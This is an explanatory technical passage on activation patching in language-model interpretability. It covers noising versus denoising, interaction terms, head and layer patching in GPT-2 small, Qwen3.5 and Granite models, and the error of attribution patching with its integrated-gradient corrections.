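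The rest of the model has an effect as well. With the mixer held at its corrupted value, changing to the clean prompt raises the logit difference from −4 to 1. This is the pure direct effect, $\mathrm{PDE} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0) = 5$, and the three parts add up to the total:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{INT} = 3 + 5 + 2$$

The remaining 2 logits appear only when both the mixer and the rest of the model are clean, so a noising score includes them but a denoising score does not.

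Statisticians call this term the mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it with the same four outcomes. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that it can carry clinically useful information, although they say analysts often treat it as a nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also think the interaction can be informative in neural networks, and they recommend measuring it instead of trying to remove it.

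### Two components by hand

Suppose the answer depends on only two components, A and B, and neither takes input from the other. The score is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. When the experimenter patches A, B is the only other component that affects the score.

| The model needs | $Y(1,1)$ | $Y(1,0)$ | $Y(0,1)$ | $Y(0,0)$ | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
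| Either A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A and B, each adding half | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Patching B gives the same figures. The first two rows are numerical examples of the cases Heimersheim and Nanda describe, where the behavior requires both A and B or just either one. In each case, one direction of patching misses both components. A single number describes a component's effect in both directions only when the components' contributions add.

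*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example of a "both" case from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins, then works with them to attack the disease. The drug is useless without the activated proteins, so its direct effect is zero, and the proteins are useless without the drug, so its indirect effect is also zero. The treatment's entire effect comes from the interaction between the two.

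*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns the differences between the rows into a procedure for classifying connections. The procedure searches for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to "both" cases, connections that only denoising finds belong to "either" cases, and connections that both searches find are additive. The two searches need comparable thresholds, because a stricter search drops some additive connections, which the procedure then misclassifies.

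The choice of measure can also create an interaction. Suppose A and B each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −1, and the two answers are the only candidates. Their effects add on the logit scale, so there is no interaction. But the probability of the right answer rises from 0.27 with neither component to 0.73 with one and 0.95 with both, so denoising A gains 0.46 while noising it loses only 0.22. The interaction in probability is −0.24, which makes the components look partly redundant.

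### Why every component has a bypass

Later modules receive a component's output only as part of the residual stream, and a patch leaves the rest of that stream as it was in the host run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around the patched component its bypass. For a single head, the bypass is the stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP, it is the stream just before the MLP. The same applies to a recurrent mixer, since its output also joins a residual stream.

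Let $\Psi$ be the function that the rest of the model computes from the stream to the output measure, and let $z$ be the stream in the corrupted run. Write $\delta_m$ for the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and $\delta_b$ for the change in its bypass. The four outcomes are then values of one function at four points:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \Psi(z + \delta_m + \delta_b) - \Psi(z + \delta_b) - \Psi(z + \delta_m) + \Psi(z)$$

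If $\Psi$ is a straight line (or a flat plane in more dimensions), the four values cancel exactly. For the curve $\Psi(z) = z^2$ they leave $2\,\delta_m\delta_b$. In general, if $K$ is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four points,

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le K\,\lVert\delta_m\rVert\,\lVert\delta_b\rVert$$

The interaction is small if the patch hardly changes the component, if the bypass is nearly the same on both prompts, or if the later layers respond almost linearly to the two changes. It can also be small because the curvature lies in other directions. An experimenter has little control over $K$, since softmax, normalisation and the nonlinear functions in MLPs all introduce curvature, but the prompts determine the other two factors.

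This explains why denoising and noising rank heads similarly only when the prompts are close. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found rank correlations as low as 0.10 across the tasks and models they tested. When they gradually moved a head's patched output away from its clean value, the interaction grew in proportion to the distance, as expected from the bound.

The bound also explains why Jesse Vig and colleagues, in their 2020 study of gender bias, found that the effects roughly added up. They took this as support for assuming no interaction. But their prompts differed in little more than one word for a profession, which makes $\delta_m$ small, so near-additivity there gives little reason to expect it elsewhere.

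### Interactions in the indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small is the best place to check what interactions mean, because the roles of its heads were already known. It has 26 heads and completes the sentence about John and Mary. Early previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary".

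Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, so no name repeated. The table gives average effects in logits for some heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Rank | Noising (NIE) | Rank | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
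| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | +1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | +0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but the effect shrinks by almost nine-tenths when the rest of the model is clean, because other heads then supply the same name. Some of these heads do so only when a name mover fails, which is called self-repair. L9H6 ranks second by denoising effect but third from last when the rest of the model is clean, where corrupting it slightly improves the answer.

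The early heads and the S-inhibition heads show the opposite pattern. L8H6 ranks first by noising, but restoring it in the corrupted run does not help recover the clean answer. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name and doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring one head cannot make the name movers copy her name. Denoising alone would therefore miss the head that matters most in the clean run.

Averages also leave out large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the size of its mean.

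The sign of the interaction roughly indicates a head's role for the name movers and the early heads, but it is unreliable for the backup heads, which Wang and colleagues had found by removing the name movers first. Five of the eight backup heads have a negative interaction, as expected of substitutes. L11H2 has an interaction of +0.002, so by this measure it hardly depends on the rest of the model. Yet noising L11H2 in the clean run improves the logit difference by 0.359, while noising it after corrupting the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.237. L11H2 therefore does depend on other heads, but the dependence is visible only when measured against a particular group of them.

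### From one component to a group

To describe such cases, let $E(C)$ be the drop in the output when the experimenter corrupts all the components in a set $C$ in the clean run. For a single component this is the noising effect. For two components, the cross-interaction is whatever the joint drop contains beyond the sum of the separate drops:

$$X(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

$X$ has the opposite sign to INT in the two-component table. If either A or B is enough, corrupting one alone has no effect and corrupting both lowers the metric by 1, so $X = +1$, whereas INT was −1. If the model needs both, corrupting either one or both lowers the metric by 1, so $X = -1$.

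With three components there is a further term for the triple. Suppose any one of A, B and C is enough. Corrupting one of them has no effect, and neither does corrupting any two. Only corrupting all three breaks the behaviour, so every pairwise term is zero and the triple term is 1. The general formula that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove includes a term for every subset $T$ of two or more components:

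$$E(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} X(T)$$

For the 26 heads of the circuit, the second sum has 67,108,837 terms, none of which single patches measure. The noising effects of the 26 heads add up to 5.66 logits and the denoising effects to 3.51, while corrupting all 26 together has an effect of 4.75 logits.

Patching a larger unit, such as a whole MLP or a whole mixer, removes the interactions among the parts inside it, because the experimenter changes those parts together. The interactions between that unit and the rest of the model remain.

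Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this with whole MLPs in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Corrupting MLP 1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and corrupting MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each MLP matters more when the other is corrupted. MLP 0 had the opposite relation to MLPs 1, 2 and 3, with cross-interactions of −0.286, −0.391 and −0.361. This is consistent with a chain, in which corrupting an early MLP also corrupts part of the input to the later ones.

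We can also treat the whole circuit as one unit and the other 118 heads as another. Corrupting all 144 heads causes a drop of 3.68 logits, which is less than the 4.75 from corrupting the circuit alone. The cross-interaction between the two units is −2.52, which implies a drop of about 1.45 from corrupting the other heads alone, since $4.75 + 1.45 - 2.52 = 3.68$.

The last token is "to" in both prompts, so only attention can bring information about the names to its position. If every head has its corrupted output, the stream at that position should match the corrupted run, and 3.68 should be the total effect. Corrupting only the circuit therefore leaves the answer 1.07 logits worse than in the corrupted run. Restoring the other 118 heads in the corrupted run makes the answer worse, but so does corrupting them in the clean run, which means the sign of their effect depends on whether the circuit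 works.

The complete boundary is the only unit that leaves no bypass, so it is the only one with no interaction, but patching it does not locate any computation. Because $\delta_b = 0$ there, denoising, noising and the total effect are equal.

Other studies of the same task also found interactions between groups of heads. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), the effect of removing two groups together differed from the sum of their separate effects by 1.830 logits. A model that gave each group a separate additive effect predicted new combinations fairly well ($R^2$ = 0.752), but adding terms for pairs of groups improved the predictions. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the circuit. Heads with the same role were mostly redundant, while a pair from the early part of the circuit mostly worked in combination. By contrast, the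 effects of a random set of heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* were roughly additive.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) gives some support to adding up single effects. It measured interactions between pairs of the most important MLP neurons, with 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The interactions were noisy, and their sum on a given prompt correlated only weakly with the shortfall of the single-neuron effects (0.20 and 0.18). The paper therefore keeps the additive ranking as a first approximation. Single neurons make much smaller changes than heads or mixers, so the bound above suggests that interactions between them should be weaker.

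### Mechanisms that single patches cannot tell apart

A component's effect may also change when a particular earlier component changes. Researchers who describe circuits tend to assume that it doesn't, since they combine effects measured one at a time. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether the experiments behind such a description could have detected the change.

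Take two components, where A feeds B, and summarise the output of each by one number, $a$ and $b$. Both are 0 in the clean run. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes to $b = 2a$. Compare two possible mechanisms for the output:

$$y_1 = a + b, \qquad y_2 = a + b + a(b - 2a)$$

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, B recomputes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
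| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Patch both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two mechanisms give the same output whenever the experimenter patches only one component, whatever the size of the patch. This is because the additional term contains the factors $a$, which is zero when A is clean, and $b - 2a$, which is zero when B recomputes. The mechanisms still describe different computations, since raising $b$ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to $y_1$, but adds 1 to $y_2$ when A is clean and 2 when A is patched.

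The more components there are, the more such alternatives exist. Suppose the mechanism can be any cubic polynomial in the components' outputs, and all connections are linear. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients. Patching A alone varies the outputs along a line, on which a cubic polynomial has four coefficients, and the same is true of patching B alone. Both lines include the clean run, so single patches can determine at most seven of the ten coefficients. The undetermined share is 30.0% with two components and 71.4% with five.

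Which terms single patches can miss also depends on how A and B are connected. If the connection is a normalisation, single patches can miss only terms of degree five or higher, and if it is a softmax or a gate, they can't miss any polynomial term. This is because a curved connection moves the recomputed states off any simple line. The proofs cover idealised connections between single numbers, so they don't show that any trained network contains a mechanism that single patches would miss completely.

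Kadu and colleagues studied trained models using 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks. In each run, they patched the outputs of two attention modules, first separately and then together. They summarised each output by how far it pointed towards one answer and away from the other. Single patches were always at least slightly sensitive to every cubic alternative, because the recomputed values scattered around the line instead of lying exactly on it.

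However, the single patches would often have barely revealed such an interaction. The term they constrain poorly, the counterpart of $a(b - 2a)$, can be calculated from the single patches themselves. In 171 of the 185 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger on the joint patches than on the single ones. To check that joint patches don't simply enlarge every term, the team compared it with 200 random terms in each run, and in 180 runs it had a higher ratio than 95% of them. These figures show how visible such an interaction would be if the model had one, but not whether it has one. The team also devised the analysis after inspecting the runs.

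Comparing single and joint patching requires the same range of patch sizes in both. In the experiments, single patches went up to 1.5 times as far as the donor's value, but joint patches at first stopped at the donor's value. In 105 of the runs with these mismatched ranges, joint patching seemed to constrain at least one alternative less well than single patching did. When the ranges matched, the number fell to 9.

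### The four-point test

The example also shows what would settle the matter. Let $F(a, b)$ be the output when the experimenter sets both components, and let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be their clean values. Kadu and colleagues compute

$$T = \big[F(a, b) - F(a, b_0)\big] - \big[F(a_0, b) - F(a_0, b_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of patching B after A has changed, and the second is the effect of the same patch in an otherwise clean run. If $T$ is zero, the patch has the same effect in both cases. In the example, $T$ is 0 for $y_1$ and 1 for $y_2$. Single patches give only the second bracket, so the test needs two further runs for each pair of values.

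They applied it to the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers in the indirect-object circuit, with four S-inhibition heads as A and three name movers as B. On three prompts, 31 of the 36 combinations passed a screen for readable outputs, and they tested each of these in 256 joint states. The typical size of $T$ (its root mean square) had a median of 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Single states could deviate more, and the largest deviation within a combination had a median of 17.4% of that effect.

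A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. In all eight, the typical $T$ stayed below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, as the two size criteria required. The replication was also meant to compare these heads with early heads that have no known role in the task. That comparison failed because $T$ was too close to numerical noise to measure reliably for most of the early heads, so under the study's own rule the result as a whole remains exploratory.

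The two additional runs were hard to replace. The team fitted a cubic polynomial to the single patches and used it to predict $T$, but its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero.

### Large interactions and a small change

INT and $T$ have the same form, since each compares the effect of one component in two settings of something else, but they vary different things. The interaction of −2.281 for L9H9 therefore need not contradict the change of 2.62% for name movers.

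Vaidyanathan and colleagues switch the entire prompt, which changes the whole bypass of L9H9 and lets every later module respond to the mixture. Kadu and colleagues change one S-inhibition head and leave the rest on the clean prompt. A component can depend heavily on the rest of the model without depending much on any single part of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found this, since no cross-interaction between L9H9 and a single backup head exceeded 0.146 logits.

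The S-inhibition heads have large interactions in the first study, such as +1.236 for L8H6. They affect the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and in that study the name movers recompute after each patch. The four-point test fixes the name mover's output, so the S-inhibition head cannot change what that name mover writes. The test measures only whether the two outputs add up once both are in place. Kadu and colleagues point out that this leaves the route through the name mover's query untested, and that their result does not contradict the published circuit.

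Suppose that, in the recall task in Qwen3.5-9B, A is the recurrent mixers of layers 16 to 18, which specify the key to look up, and B is the attention output of layer 19. The four-point test might well give a value near zero, because two vectors in the stream can add up almost perfectly even if one determined the other. To show that A controls B, an experimenter needs a run in which B is recomputed, and has to measure what B then writes.

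## Patching groups of layers, and finding the groups

Transplanting layers 16 to 18 together redirected 99% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted those layers one at a time, none of them redirected any answers, so a sweep over single layers would have missed them. But a wider patch also carries more of the donor run into the host, and patching everything at a boundary reproduces the donor in any model, so the experimenter wants the narrowest group that still has the effect.

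### When to widen a patch

The usual sign that layers should be patched as a group is that patching the residual stream changes the output, while patching the individual modules that write to it has little effect. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found only marginal effects from single-layer patches. The cells with the strongest effects in its patching map formed rectangles, so it patched two-by-two squares of cells. It avoided larger windows because they may exaggerate how localised the computation is.

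Zhang and Nanda found evidence for that worry. When they patched MLPs one layer at a time in GPT-2 XL, they saw a fairly weak peak at layer 15, which became more pronounced as they widened the window. A sharp peak in a windowed map can therefore come partly from the window. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses sliding windows of two and four layers. It takes a larger effect to mean that recovery adds up across the window, and does not conclude that the layers in it all do the same job.

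Sliding windows can also mix layer types. Of the 30 windows of three neighbouring layers in Qwen3.5-9B, 22 contain both attention and recurrent layers. Zeng and colleagues instead treated each uninterrupted run of recurrent layers as a group, which gives eight groups of three.

### Finding the layer that does the lookup

They first looked for the layer where the answer appears. They cut the model off after each layer in turn, fed the stream straight into the final normalisation and unembedding, and checked which of the eight dictionary values had the highest logit. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

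The retrieval score stayed at 0 up to layer 18, and keeping layer 19, an attention layer, raised it to 0.67. General knowledge built up more gradually. With 24 of its 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its retrieval score but only 47% of its score on six standard benchmarks.

Truncation can miss an answer that the stream already contains in a form the unembedding cannot decode, so it is better for choosing candidates than for drawing conclusions. Here it suggested that layer 19 does the lookup, so the recurrent group just before it (layers 16 to 18) was an obvious one to test.

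### The early group

Removing layers 0 to 2 destroyed retrieval, although transplanting their outputs at the last position changed nothing. Most of the damage came from layer 0, since removing it alone cut accuracy to 0.05.

To find out what this group contributes, Zeng and colleagues edited the dictionary. They changed "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", then replaced the group's output at "yellow" with the output they had recorded for "red". The model answered "red" in 98% of cases. Exchanging the keys of two entries and restoring their original outputs worked equally often. The same patch on any other group had no effect.

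However, restoring the input embeddings worked in 100% of cases. The token's identity was therefore available before the first layer, and the group only had to preserve it. They confirmed this by replacing the whole group with a fixed linear map, fitted to its inputs and outputs and applied to each token separately. Retrieval accuracy stayed at 1.00. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the original layers also do work that this task does not require.

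They call these layers the Encode group. Setting the group's mixers to zero raised perplexity to 1,059, so the model could barely predict text. But the group is necessary for retrieval only because later layers need its output in the form they received during training, which is a reason to interpret removal experiments with caution.

### Three layers together, and one at a time

Zeng and colleagues call layers 16 to 18 the Address group. The table compares it with the corresponding groups in two smaller models. Transplant scores are the share of pairs in which the host gave the donor's answer, and removal scores are the accuracy that remained after removal.

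| Model | Layers | Transplant, whole group | Transplant, best single layer | Removal, whole group | Removal, most damaging single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 12–14 | 99% | 0% | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16–18 | 99% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Granite 4.0-1B | 16–24 | 100% | 93% | 0.00 | 0.73 |

The single transplants probably fail in Qwen3.5-9B because each of the three layers has its own recurrent state, which in the host run comes from a question about mango. If the experimenter transplants only the output of layer 16, layers 17 and 18 still compute from the host's states and add vectors that point to mango. Single transplants do have a small effect on a finer measure, layer 19's attention. Transplanting layer 18 alone moved 0.10 of that attention to the donor's entry, compared with 0.78 for the whole group and at most 0.01 without a patch.

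In Granite 4.0-1B, layer 23 alone accounts for most of the effect, so the number of layers to patch together depends on the model as well as the task. The comparison covers single layers and the whole group but not pairs, so it doesn't show whether two of the three layers in Qwen3.5-9B would be enough.

Zeng and colleagues next tested how the group affects layer 19, which matches a query at the last position against keys at the dictionary entries. They computed the query with the group removed and kept the original keys, then did the reverse. They measured selectivity, the log of the attention on the right entry minus the average log attention on the others. It was 5.45 in the intact model, 1.36 with the altered query and 4.80 with the altered keys. The right entry received the most attention in about half of the prompts with the altered query and in all of them with the altered keys. The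 group therefore affects layer 19 mainly through the query.

### What the recurrent state carries

To find the source of the group's output at the last position, Zeng and colleagues ran donor and host up to the second-to-last token, copied the donor's recurrent states in layers 16 to 18 into the host, and let the host process its own last token. The model gave the donor's answer in 99% of cases. Copying the states of layers 0 to 2 or 12 to 14 had no effect, and neither did replacing the input to layers 16 to 18 at the last position while keeping the host's states. The states of layers 16 to 18 therefore determine which entry the model looks up.

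This result is compatible with that of Afendulev and colleagues, whose hybrid models retrieved essentially no stored values when they kept only the recurrent state of the context. Afendulev and colleagues took the state before the question and deleted the key-value cache, so the state would have had to supply the value itself. Zeng and colleagues took the state after the question had named the key, and left the dictionary in the cache. The state therefore had to hold only "mango", and layer 19 could still get "wood" from the cache.

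The opposite condition also fits this account. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B still retrieved 94% of the values. The recurrent layers processed the question as usual, so they could form the retrieval target from scratch.

Neither experiment shows how long a state can hold such a target, because the key comes just a few tokens before the end of each prompt.

### Borrowing the layers of another model

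If the Address group performs a recognisable computation, the corresponding group from another model might be able to replace it. Zeng and colleagues tried this swap between Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. The two families have different internal vectors, so the researchers fitted linear maps between the two sets of vectors on paired activations, without retraining either model.

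They first transplanted only the group's output at the last position. A vector from Qwen3.5-0.8B redirected Granite 4.0-1B in 98% of cases, and a vector from Granite redirected Qwen in 91%.

Replacing the group itself is a harder test, because the borrowed layers have to process the receiver's sequence and compute the target themselves. The table shows retrieval accuracy.

| Donor and receiver | Receiver's group deleted | Linear map instead | Donor's group, mixers set to zero | Donor's group |
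|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0-1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0-7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The controls in the middle columns test whether the fitted maps could restore retrieval by themselves. A linear map alone reached at most 0.30, and the donor's group without its mixers reached at most 0.28, so it was the recurrent computation that restored retrieval.

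The last row has the weakest result. Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off after layer 19 to stop later layers from compensating. After the cut, the otherwise intact model scored 0.75, and the borrowed layers reached 0.46. In Granite 4.0-7B, the computation is split across two groups of layers with an attention layer between them, and the experiment ran the two groups in sequence without that layer.

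The two groups in Granite 4.0-7B also show why it helps to measure something besides the answer. Transplanting the first group moved 0.80 of the attention in layer 25 to the donor's entry but changed only 3% of the answers, because layer 35 still used the host's query. Transplanting both groups changed every answer. Someone who measured only the answers would probably have discarded the first group.

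### Several groups in larger models

In the four Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, one group directs three attention layers. No single group redirects the answer in the two larger models. The figures for the whole series appear to be averages over three prompt formats, which would explain why removal in the 9B model gives 0.92 here and 1.00 on the main format.

| Model | Address groups (layers) | Transplant | Removal |
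|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16–18 | 70% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16–18 | 98% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32–34, 36–38, 40–42, 44–46, 48–50 | 98% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24–26, 28–30, 32–34 | 75% | 0.34 |

In the 27B model, the first three groups direct attention layers 39 and 43, and the last two direct layers 51 and 59. In the 35B model, a mixture of experts, each of the three groups directs the attention layer that follows it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the spread to a change in how the later attention layers receive the query. In smaller models, the first of these layers influences the next ones, so redirecting it is enough. In larger models it does not, so each layer must be redirected separately.

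Removal affects the two large models very differently, and the study does not explain why. The 27B result is also weaker evidence of location than the 9B result, because it requires transplanting 15 recurrent layers, nearly a third of those in the model. Such a patch covers everything the recurrent mixers add at the last position between layers 32 and 50.

### When the single effects add up to too much

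In the recall task, the single layers had no effect on the answer, so their sum told the experimenter nothing about the group. The single effects can also exceed the joint one. In Liu's experiment, where Pythia-1B answers "cat" because every example has that label, patching attention outputs from a balanced prompt at the last position gave these recoveries:

| Attention layers patched | Recovery |
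|---|---|
| 7 | 47.8% |
| 11 | 42.4% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| Sum of the three | 116.1% |
| 7, 10 and 11 together | 98.4% |

The sum exceeds the joint effect by 17.7 percentage points, which would happen if the layers supplied some of the same information. But the size of the gap depends on the measurement, so I would not put much weight on the overlap. Liu also tested all 560 sets of three attention layers in the 16-layer model, and in that test the same three layers recovered 113.5%, almost as much as the sum.

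The full search also found a better set, layers 7, 8 and 11, which recovered 125.4% even though layer 8 alone recovered less than 11%. Ranking the layers by their individual effects and taking the top three would have missed this set.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the joint effect on the same task is instead larger than the sum of the single effects. Liu patched five layers together and recovered 89.2%. The best single layer recovers 6.7%, so the single effects of five layers can add up to at most 33.5%. Single effects therefore don't predict the size of a joint effect, or whether it will be larger or smaller than their sum.

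### Does a wide patch carry too much?

Patching three mixers replaces everything in their outputs that differs between the two runs, and the computation of interest may be only a small part of that difference. Patching enough layers will redirect the model regardless of what those layers do.

Patching control groups of the same size tests whether patching that many layers is enough to produce the effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, the other seven groups of three recurrent layers redirected no answers, and neither did transplanting layers 16 to 18 at the dictionary entries instead of the last position. In Pythia-1B, sets of three attention layers recovered 18.0% on average, and only 1.4% of the sets recovered more than 80%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing eleven name-copying heads from GPT-2 small had almost twice the effect predicted from removing them separately (1.30 against 0.67). For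 a random set of the same size, the separate effects roughly added up to the joint effect, so the excess came from those particular heads and not from removing eleven at once.

Control groups need to be comparable in position as well as size. A group after the last relevant attention layer cannot redirect the lookup, so a zero effect from patching it provides little evidence about the effect of patch width.

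The other reply is to narrow the patch in steps once it works, with each step excluding some of what the first patch carried. A group of three layers has only six smaller subsets to test. After that, the experimenter can patch fewer positions, patch the query separately from the keys, or replace the state but not the input, as Zeng and colleagues did.

In their study, the donor and host had the same dictionary in the same order, so it remains unclear whether the transplanted vectors identify the key or only the position of its entry.

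### What a full search would cost

Liu could test every set of three attention layers because Pythia-1B has only 16. The table lists the number of patches for Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 sequence mixers and 896 heads. Its figures are based on 100 prompt pairs per patch and a machine that completes 100 patched runs a second.

| Components patched at once | Number of patches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One mixer | 32 | 32 seconds |
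| Two mixers | 496 | 8 minutes |
| Any run of neighbouring mixers | 528 | 9 minutes |
| One head | 896 | 15 minutes |
| Three mixers | 4,960 | 83 minutes |
| Two heads | 400,960 | 4.6 days |
| Any set of mixers | 4,294,967,295 | 136 years |

Testing every possible set of heads would require a number of patches with 270 digits. Testing every run of neighbouring mixers takes little compute and would have found layers 16 to 18 without any knowledge of the architecture. It would not have found layers 7, 10 and 11 in Pythia-1B as a separate set, since they aren't all neighbours.

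Most studies therefore score components one at a time and combine the highest-scoring ones. This can miss components that matter mainly in combination, as it would have missed layer 8 in Pythia-1B. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, three of ten heads in GPT-2 small had almost no effect alone but contributed clearly in pairs.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching makes the one-at-a-time scores much cheaper by estimating them from gradients. Let $a_i$ be the activation of component $i$ in the host run, $a_i'$ its activation in the donor run, and $M$ the output measure. The estimated effect of the patch is

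$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \nabla_{a_i} M \cdot (a_i' - a_i)$$

The gradient is the rate at which $M$ changes with each number in the activation, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant from the host's value to the donor's. One forward pass on the donor prompt, plus one forward and one backward pass on the host prompt, gives the estimates for every head and mixer at once.

The estimate fails when the rate changes between the host's value and the donor's. Suppose the output depends on how an attention head divides its weight between two entries. The weight on the donor's entry is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score minus the other entry's. If $s$ is −6 in the host and 6 in the donor, the true weight rises from 0.002 to 0.998. The slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, which misses 97% of the effect.

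*AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention of this kind as one of two main causes of missed components. The other is cancellation, where large positive and negative effects nearly balance and a small error in either hides the component. The paper addresses the first by recomputing the softmax exactly when patching queries and keys, and using the gradient only for the rest of the computation. It addresses the second by randomly dropping parts of the gradient during the backward pass. It also checks for missed components by patching random subsets of those with low scores.

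*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of attribution patching's error to the layers after the patched component. To second order, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. This curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it, so corrections that consider only the component itself are unlikely to work.

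One more backward pass gives the missing term. In GPT-2, on the task of naming the indirect object, one correction reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18.1% to 12.0% of the range of true effects. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced it to 3.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced it from 19.8% to 3.5%. On factual prompts, the same correction reduced Llama's error only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

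The correction can also overshoot. In Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and five steps brought it down to 18.0%. To save computation, Zhang and Wang first estimate which components need correcting. In GPT-2, correcting only those gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

### What integrated gradients repair

Integrated-gradient methods take the slope at several points between host and donor and average it:

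$$\hat{\Delta}_i^{\mathrm{IG}} = (a_i' - a_i) \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} \nabla_{a_i} M\!\left(a_i + \tfrac{k - 1/2}{Z}\,(a_i' - a_i)\right)$$

In the attention example, the slopes at five points are 0.008, 0.076, 0.25, 0.076 and 0.008. Their average times 12 is 1.005, close to the true change of 0.995. The curve is steepest between the two runs, where plain attribution patching does not measure the slope.

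Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between modules instead of the modules themselves, and EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. One version of EAP-IG interpolates the input embeddings and needs about $Z$ passes, while another interpolates the activations layer by layer and needs about $Z$ times the number of layers in passes. Interpolating separately for every head in an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task, according to Zhang and Wang.

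The repair clearly improves the circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built circuits from the top 5% of edges and measured how much of the model's behaviour they recovered. EAP-IG's circuits recovered more than 0.3 in all 69 cases, with a median of 0.90, while plain EAP's circuits recovered less than 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), EAP-IG did better than EAP in seven of eight comparisons.

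More elaborate paths have not clearly helped. EAP-GP adapts the path to avoid flat regions, but *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found it worse than EAP-IG on both tasks it tested. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that a few components cause most of the error and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. It therefore patches a few components exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest.

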